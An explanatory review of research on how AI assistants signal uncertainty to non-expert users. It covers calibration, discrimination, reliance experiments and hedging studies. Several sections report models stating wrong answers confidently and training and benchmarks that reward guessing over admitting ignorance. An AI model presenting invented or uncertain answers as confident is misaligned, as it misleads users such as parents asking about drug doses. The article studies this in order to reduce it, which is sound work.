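# How AI Assistants Can Tell Non-Expert Users What They Are Unsure Of

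## What AI uncertainty is and how experiments test ways of communicating it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions about health, money and law for lay users, people without professional training in the subject they ask about. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), systems that produce text one piece at a time. Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen a feverish child can have, and the assistant confidently replies with a figure in milligrams. The figure may well be right, but a wrong answer would usually read just as smoothly, and a parent who doesn't know the dose has little to check it against. Communicating uncertainty means attaching to the answer a signal of how likely it is to be right, such as a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", a percentage, or a highlighted passage. Researchers can test whether a given signal helps the parent.

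### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. For example, a friend might be "80% sure" that the pharmacy stays open until nine. An assistant can state its confidence in the same way, or researchers can calculate a figure from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it produces. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the whole answer. He describes the result as a measure of fluency that partly reflects the model's usual language patterns, so a high score doesn't directly show that the answer is true.

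Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an LLM that reports 75% confidence on many answers. If the LLM is well calibrated, 75% of those answers will be right. Similarly, if weather forecasts are well calibrated, it will rain on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast.

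Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a source of advice can have excellent calibration without any discrimination. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated over a year, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who gives 90% before most wet days and 10% before most dry ones does discriminate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* about a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The same is true of uncertainty expressed in words, since users can't tell which answers are less reliable if a model hedges them all equally.

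Cacioli compares two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and gets 80% right. B's average confidence is 88%, eight points too high, so B does worse on expected calibration error, the usual summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Yet users can tell from B's scores which answers need a second look, which they can't do with A because its scores are all the same. A user who accepts every answer is still better off with A, which is right more often. B is better for a user who acts on the scores, say by taking every 60% answer to a pharmacist.

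According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), users misread a confidence score when it is poorly calibrated, while a score with no discrimination gives them no information. Poor calibration is easier to fix. If answers labelled 95% turn out to be right 80% of the time, a developer can relabel them 80%. But if every answer gets the same score, relabelling can't show users which answers are more likely to be right.

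Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one (AUROC). A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published scores on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, though the models tested include GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a discrimination score of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding the less confident answers, they also had to withhold 52% of the right ones.

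### Doubt from chance and doubt from missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and a better model could not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, whose flips no amount of data can help predict with better than 50% accuracy. Similarly, if a drug upsets the stomach of one patient in ten, an assistant that knows the exact rate still can't be certain whether it will affect the patient who is asking. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. If the training text barely mentions a rarely prescribed drug, the model may give an unreliable maximum dose, but the user can find the correct one in the package leaflet. The difference matters to users because checking a source resolves only epistemic uncertainty.

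Some researchers think the division is too simple for chat assistants. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in LLM agents, argues that it doesn't account for the back-and-forth of a real conversation. If the parent leaves out her child's weight, for example, the doubt about the dose looks irreducible because no amount of medical knowledge will produce the right one, but the assistant can remove that doubt by asking for the weight.

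### The advice-then-decide experiment

Records of real conversations are a poor guide to whether a signal of uncertainty works, because they show a user's next message but very little of what the user believed or went on to do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own material. Researchers therefore mostly run experiments. Participants, usually recruited online, face questions to which the researchers know the answers. An assistant gives advice that is right on some questions and wrong on others, and each participant then submits a final answer. Researchers randomly assign participants to see either the plain advice or the same advice with, say, a hedge added, so any reliable difference between the groups' decisions comes from the hedge. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the assistant as advisor.

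Experiments differ in whether participants give their own answer before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 collected the person's answer first, while four showed the advice immediately (a few did both). Collecting an answer first lets researchers see what the advice changed. It also gets people thinking, which is why Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, required it, because paid participants with no stake in the question may otherwise rely on the advice more than they would outside an experiment.

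Asking people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's makes an experiment less realistic, since a parent with a sick child does not write down a guess before asking. On hard questions, a first answer may also be worthless. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) skipped it for that reason in *I'm Not Sure, But…* and used a comparison group without the AI instead. That group reached the same answers as the AI 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw the AI's answers.

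That comparison uses the simplest measure in the field, the agreement rate: the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the assistant's. It takes no account of who was right. For that, researchers have to sort the cases by whether the advice was correct:

- Overreliance is accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong. The parent gives the wrong dose because the assistant recommended it.
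- Underreliance is rejecting the assistant's answer when it is right. The parent distrusts a correct dose and gives half of it.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.
- Decision accuracy is the share of the user's final decisions that are right, whoever deserves the credit.

Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured decision accuracy and 13 measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. This imbalance is a little worrying because a signal that makes people distrust all of an AI's advice will reduce overreliance, and a study that does not count the good advice they rejected will record the signal as a success.

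Even these measures can mislead when a person and the assistant agree. If the parent already had the wrong dose in mind and the assistant gives the same wrong dose, a plain count includes this as overreliance, although the advice changed nothing. Studies that record a person's answer before showing the advice can avoid this by looking only at cases where the advice could have made a difference. Raees and Papangelis name two rates for these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switched to the right answer when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies use this approach.

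When the answer is a number, people can also go part of the way, and researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a homeowner guesses that a new boiler costs £2,000, the assistant estimates £3,000, and the homeowner settles on £2,250, the weight is 250/1,000, or 0.25. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the weight can fall below zero or rise above one, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant in Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task changed their estimate from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3.

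If a person treats the advice as *r* times as precise as their own estimate and averages the two in that proportion, the weight equals *r*/(1 + *r*), so advice that seems three times as precise gets a weight of 0.75. A signal of doubt should lower both *r* and the weight. However, the weight measures only how much the advice influenced the person, so someone who fully adopts a very inaccurate estimate also has a weight of one.

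Most of these studies recruit lay people (20 of the 22 in the review), and half of them list as a limitation that the tasks had little to do with the participants' expertise or interests. Lay participants are appropriate for studying how to warn lay users. The lack of stakes seems a more serious problem, since a wrong answer in an online survey doesn't harm the participant.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

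Many studies ask people how much they trust the assistant, which is easier than measuring how much they rely on it. Some measure beliefs about how capable or honest the assistant is, and others measure trust intention, a user's stated willingness to use or depend on it. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, so a user may trust an assistant without relying on it, or the reverse.

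In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with an LLM, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants rated the LLM as more trustworthy than the human advisers by almost a full standard deviation. Donations averaged £25.8 after talking to the LLM, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant. When advisers named a sum, the LLM's averaged £36.7 and the humans' £35.9, so following either would have led to similar donations. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored the LLM's advice despite trusting it. And since a donation has no correct amount, the experiment cannot show whether people relied on the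 advice appropriately.

Students showed the opposite pattern in interviews and think-aloud sessions reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). They said they distrusted AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily anyway. Their trust depended on how competent they thought it was, while their reliance depended more on the social side of asking a machine rather than an expert. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows a third pattern, where first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI but did not change beliefs about its trustworthiness.

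Even if people's trust ratings matched their behaviour perfectly, the two measures would not show whether people catch an assistant's mistakes, which matters most. Raees and Papangelis observe that a person can trust an assistant highly and follow it faithfully because it tends to confirm what they already think.

### When a warning helps

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a user working alone would get half of any set of them right. If the user accepts every answer, the total is 70. Now suppose the assistant flags 20 of its answers as doubtful, and the user answers those questions alone, getting ten right. The total rises above 70 only if more than ten of the flagged answers were wrong.

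| | No flags | 20 flags, 15 on wrong answers | 20 flags at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answers accepted | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Right answers set aside | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| User's own right answers on flagged questions | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total right | 70 | 75 | 66 |

With well-placed flags, the user gives up five right answers from the assistant and gains ten, for a total of 75. With random flags, the user gives up 14 to gain the same ten and ends at 66, which is worse than with no warning. Random flags still cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 30 to 24, so a researcher who measured only overreliance would call them an improvement.

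When users fall back on their own judgement, flagging helps if they are right more often than the assistant on the flagged questions. If they can instead take flagged questions to a pharmacist who is always right, even random flags raise the total to 76 correct answers, but so would calling the pharmacist about any 20 questions chosen at random. Well-placed flags raise the total to 85 with the same number of calls. In both situations, well-placed flags lead to nine more correct answers than random ones, and all nine come from discrimination.

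In both flagged columns the user accepts 80 answers, so the amount of reliance is the same and only its quality differs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from theirs. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

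A simplified version of their accounting can be applied to the example. An ideal user would set aside all 30 wrong answers and end up with 85 correct ones. An ideal user who could set aside only 20 would end up with 80. Both users who see flags therefore lose five correct answers by setting aside too few. The user with well-placed flags loses another five by setting aside answers that were already correct, and the user with random flags loses another 14 that way.

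Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and telling participants to trust the AI less overall would not have fixed that. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI outperformed people so consistently that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on accepting all of the AI's answers.

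Cacioli's measurements of four small open models are consistent with this. The better a model's confidence indicated whether it was right, the more its accuracy rose when it withheld its least confident answers. Ranking the models by either measure gave the same order, but ranking them by plain accuracy did not predict the gain. With only four models, two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

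The arithmetic also affects how to interpret the experiments. To collect enough mistakes to study, researchers often make the assistant wrong far more often than a real one would be. Kim and colleagues made it wrong half the time, as did Bo and colleagues in their multiple-choice task. A user who is right half the time alone loses nothing by rejecting that assistant's answers at random, and a user who can look things up gains. But if the assistant is right on 90 questions in 100 and the first user answers 20 randomly flagged questions alone, the total correct falls from 90 to 82.

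## How well assistants know their own accuracy, and how certain users take them to be

Flags help only if most of them mark wrong answers, so an assistant needs to estimate which of its answers are wrong. Researchers get this estimate from an LLM by reading the probabilities it gives to its words, asking it the same question repeatedly and comparing the answers, or asking it how sure it is.

### Reading the probabilities of the words

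An LLM writes by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text and then choosing one. On a multiple-choice question the next piece is usually a letter, which makes the probabilities easy to use. Suppose the model gives 0.54 to "A", 0.09 to "B", 0.06 each to "C" and "D", and the remaining 0.25 to other text. The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.75, and dividing 0.54 by 0.75 gives a confidence of 0.72 in A.

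Confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same fact can be worded in many ways. If the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "every six hours" and 0.45 to "four times a day", neither number reflects the 0.9 it assigns to that schedule overall. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, avoided this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and comparing the probabilities of those two words. If "true" gets 0.6 and "false" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. On 5,000 trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, these scores had a discrimination of 0.85.

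Both versions fail when the training text repeats a mistake, because a popular misconception can get a high probability too. They also require access to the probabilities, which users of an ordinary chat window don't have.

### Comparing repeated answers

The second method needs only the text. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, take one answer, generate *K* more to the same question, and have another LLM judge whether each of these contradicts a given sentence of the first:

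confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers / *K*)

If three of ten further answers contradict the sentence, its confidence is 0.7.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question works well on facts the model has not learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer contradicts the other two, so each scores zero.

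Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't catch a mistake that it makes every time. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered two or three instead of one. One of those wrong numbers must have come up five or more times, so at least four of the other nine answers agreed with it, giving it a confidence of 0.44 or higher. The formula also misses some invented claims because it counts contradictions rather than confirmations. If an invented side effect appears in one answer and the other ten don't mention it, it scores a perfect 1.

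The method also takes a lot of computation, because each of the ten extra answers requires another run of the model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a version with only two answers per question on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the model judged its two answers consistent, the system gave the first one. Otherwise, it declined to answer. Over 4,326 factual questions, all four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The check discards a right first answer whenever the second is wrong.

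### Asking the model

The third method, which works with any assistant, is to ask it how sure it is. If it replies "90%" for each of 20 answers and 14 are right, it has overstated its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

An assistant's stated confidence is text generated by the same model as its answers, so whatever makes the answers overconfident can affect the stated confidence too. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read from the model's probabilities, although prompting the model to reason step by step about the answer made its stated confidence better calibrated. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four LLMs to predict how well they would do at tasks like trivia and forecasting football games. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, and when asked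 again afterwards, only the people seemed able to adjust their estimates.

The three methods measure how strongly a model favours an answer, how stable the answer is, or what the model writes when someone asks about it. None of them checks the answer against the outside world. Answers that score well on these measures are often right, but a parent asking about a dose needs to know when they are wrong.

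### Why training rewards confident guesses

Some wrong answers come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained this way will make errors even if every statement in the collection is true.

Their argument turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible false statements on a subject, and say that the model "accepts" a statement if its probability of writing it is above 1/1,000. If it accepts 300 of the false ones, it must write false statements more than 30% of the time, because 300 probabilities above 1/1,000 add up to more than 0.3. Now test it on a mixture that is half true statements and half false ones. The 300 mistakes are 30% of the false half, or 15% of the whole test, and twice 15% is 30% again. The general result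 is:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small for something like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a weak kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound only because its δ is large.

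For a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a stranger's birthday, a model that hasn't seen the date can't judge which date is right any better than chance. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Capital cities appear often, so models rarely get them wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that this pattern is a particular concern in health and law, because these fields are full of rare terms and people turn to a model for expertise they lack.

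Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but the tests they use to compare models often reward guessing. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it scores best by always guessing.

Published scores show this effect. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on plain accuracy.

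As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining scores zero, then a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. Stating the penalty in the question lets a model guess when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large. GPT-5-mini beat o4-mini once the researchers scored them this way.

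Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get more reward for a plausible made-up answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

I think it would be too strong to conclude that these incentives make overconfidence inevitable.

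GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can produce a model that declines to answer more often and gets only slightly fewer questions right. The case study with four frontier models changed only how the researchers prompted and scored models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how a model trained under the new scoring would behave.

### How well models put their confidence into words

Even a good internal estimate doesn't help a user who never sees it. Liu and Cohan tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use each hedge for a consistent level of confidence. They deliberately allowed a model to use "probably" differently from people, as long as it did so consistently.

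They measured a model's confidence in each sentence by comparing its repeated answers, then averaged the confidence of all the sentences in which it used a given hedge. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, its value for that model is 0.85. They then checked how far this value was from the confidence of new sentences containing the same hedge, across 11 sets of questions.

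Within one set of questions, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. It was larger when the values given to hedges in one set were applied to another, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. The same hedge may therefore reflect quite different levels of confidence on medical and legal questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 within a set and 0.12 across sets, but its hedges had very similar values, so readers could learn little from which one it used.

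Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next. Much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers counted as a separate category. When they removed those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge seems more informative than which hedge it contains. The prompts also told the models to hedge when uncertain, which an ordinary user's question doesn't do.

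Training can help a model express its uncertainty more faithfully. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, do this in two steps. First they train the model to write a confidence score beside each sentence, and reward it when the score is close to the confidence they estimate by comparing its repeated answers. Then another LLM turns the scores into hedges that suit the reader and the subject. Developers can change these hedges without retraining the model.

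What is new is an extra reward for self-assessment. After writing an answer, the model predicts what share of its scores are close to the mark. Suppose eight out of ten are, and it predicts 0.6. The researchers compute:

*Z* = 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96

If the answer's scores are better than average for that question, the training method multiplies that part of the training signal by 1 + *Z*, here 1.96. With a prediction of 0.1, the multiplier would have been 1.51. Answers with both good scores and good self-assessment therefore have the most influence on the model.

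This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) without reducing the model's accuracy. The improvement also carried over to other kinds of question after training on a single dataset. Human judges preferred its hedges to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Among earlier methods, special prompts lowered accuracy, and training on fixed sentence templates made the hedges repetitive.

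However, this work mainly aims to make hedges match the model's own confidence. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time would meet that aim by stating the dose without a hedge. Liu and colleagues add separate rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy, which should help. Even if judges like a hedge, it may not help them make better decisions.

### What users infer from an ordinary answer

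In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the user. They used multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old models. They picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the models wrong more often than usual. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full sample.

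In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its normal explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence. In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that the researchers had altered, as described below. The table compares the model's confidence with people's estimates. Lower is better for calibration error, and higher is better for discrimination.

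| | Model's own confidence | Users, normal explanations | Users, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o-mini, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

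With normal explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the models' internal scores did this fairly well. People also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o-mini, but the discrimination gap was as wide as for the two older models. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

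In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", each in a long version, a short version, and a version with only the answer and the hedge. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People's estimates followed the wording closely and also rose with length. But longer explanations didn't help people spot errors, since discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the hedge. A parent who reads three paragraphs about ibuprofen may feel surer of the dose than one who reads a single line, but be no better at catching a mistake.

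At this stage the wording was unrelated to whether the model was likely to be right, but people still followed it. They were slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the normal explanations, so hedging at random may be worse than not hedging.

To see what matched wording would do, the researchers reanalyzed their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to suit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that. Both measures improved for all three models, as the last column of the table shows.

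Those figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, still better than with normal explanations, but by a smaller margin. Another 81 people who saw explanations rewritten with a different prompt showed a similar improvement. Everyone in these later experiments saw a mixture of confident and doubtful answers from the same model, which probably made the differences easier to notice.

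Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge the AI's answers, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their final answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is more likely to help someone who can check the answer, for example by ringing a pharmacist.

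Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why models write confidently when their internal scores are lower, but test neither. One is that raters may have rewarded long, convincing answers during training. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Why people expect machines to be confident

Wording may not be the only reason that people overestimate an AI's certainty. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested this without any wording. Their participants looked for a faint striped pattern in one of two patches of visual noise. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed in each choice. The researchers introduced the agent as either a person or a machine, but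 generated its choices and response times the same way either way.

They preregistered seven experiments, with 506 participants after exclusions. Four compared confidence ratings on tasks with a right answer, and people rated the machine as more confident in all four:

| Task and description of the machine | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, "robot", human-like behaviour | 54.2 | 45.7 |
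| Finding the pattern, "robot", faster and steadier behaviour | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern, "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population, "computer algorithm" | 63.2 | 59.1 |

The fifth experiment measured behaviour instead. People made a choice, saw the agent's choice, and could change their minds. When the agent disagreed, they switched about 30% of the time overall, and more often for the algorithm than for the person. In the sixth, the agents named the emotion on a face, and neither seemed more confident overall.

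That exception suggested that the effect comes from beliefs about what machines are good at. The last experiment tested this with two algorithms. People first watched one get 79% of its choices right and the other 54%. The researchers then made both equally accurate, but people still rated the first as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. A reputation for accuracy can therefore make the same behaviour look more confident, although this difference was smaller than most of the differences between machines and people.

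Participants also rated faster choices as more confident. Speed is a reasonable cue when watching a person, but a chat assistant can produce an invented answer as quickly as a true one. The gap between machine and person narrowed as people watched more choices, but it did not disappear.

These findings may not fully apply to chat assistants. The agents were "robots" and "algorithms" that picked from a few options and wrote nothing, and the researchers designed most of the experiments in 2022 and 2023, when fewer people had used a chatbot. Rating how confident an agent seems is also different from believing it is right, so the more relevant experiment here is the one on advice, in which people gave more weight to the same advice when it came from a machine. Colombatto and Fleming suggest telling users how accurate a system is overall, which could correct an inflated impression but would not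 help users tell which answers are wrong.

### How an available answer affects people's willingness to say "I don't know"

If people take an AI's answer as confident, they may stop noticing the limits of their own knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get an answer from an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

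In one experiment with 310 people, those without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. The rate dropped steeply in every experiment, but most in this one. Across several experiments combined, accuracy among participants who were not paid for correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked participants how confident they were, average ratings among those not paid for correct answers were 29.6 out of 100 in the group without the AI and 75.9 in the group with it.

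The fourth experiment shows where the answers went. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the other two rows:

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Without payment, the share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%. It would not have fallen if people had used the AI only on questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, so some people must have given up an answer they would have got right.

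Participants in the payment groups earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain from guessing only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Those with the AI asked it for help less often and got more questions right than the unpaid AI group. Even so, the averages work out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions with the AI, compared with three cents without it. The pattern was much the same in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do at the top of many search results.

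The choice of a bad model greatly limits the finding on accuracy. Access to an AI that is nearly always wrong will lower the accuracy of anyone who believes it, and a good model could have raised it. The researchers found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on these questions, apart from the hardest one. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore does not show what happens when people use a current assistant for everyday questions.

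The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to dismiss. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used unreliable advice so that following it couldn't count as sensible delegation to a good tool, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Someone who has found chatbots mostly right about films has a reason to accept the answer, and with a good model, saying "I don't know" less often would be an improvement. The experiments do show that people failed to detect bad advice on questions they often couldn't answer themselves, and most lay users are in the same position when they ask about a drug or a contract. The researchers leave open whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the AI were usually right. They also didn't compare the same wrong answers with and without a hedge, so the results don't show whether a warning would have led more people to say "I don't know".

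## Hedging in words

The simplest warning an assistant can give is a hedge, a phrase in the answer that signals doubt. It needs no extra display because it is part of the text users are already reading.

Hedges vary in strength: "probably" signals less doubt than "possibly". They also vary in position. An assistant can begin with "I'm not sure, but", or it can state a dose and mention its doubt three paragraphs later, where a worried parent may never see it. Hedges also differ in what they describe, since "I'm not sure" is about the speaker and "It's not clear" is about the evidence or the question. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in long answers, also counts longer hedges that explain the uncertainty or identify which parts may be unreliable.

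### Hedges on medical answers

In earlier marketing research, "I feel like" had persuaded people more than "It feels like". Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges with general ones to see whether the first person would also strengthen a warning.

In September 2023 they recruited US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 404 after quality checks. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most lay people wouldn't know the answer and a quick search wouldn't reveal it. Participants could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI System A". These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers picked questions so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

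One group saw plain answers beginning with "Yes" or "No", and another had no AI. For the other two groups, a hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers, and the rest of each answer stayed the same. One of these groups saw first-person hedges like "I'm not sure, but I would guess", and the other saw general ones like "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

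| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Agreement rate | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Did their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Trust intention (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

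These are estimates from statistical models fitted separately, so overall accuracy isn't exactly the average of the two rows below it.

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", raised people's accuracy by about nine points. Nearly all of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong, and people did no worse on the ones it got right. General hedges, such as "It's not clear", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two hedged groups wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than general ones.

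Trust intention fell from 3.25 to 2.91 with first-person hedges, but did not fall with general ones. This may be because 20.7% of people in the first-person group attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% in the general group. People who saw general hedges more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question.

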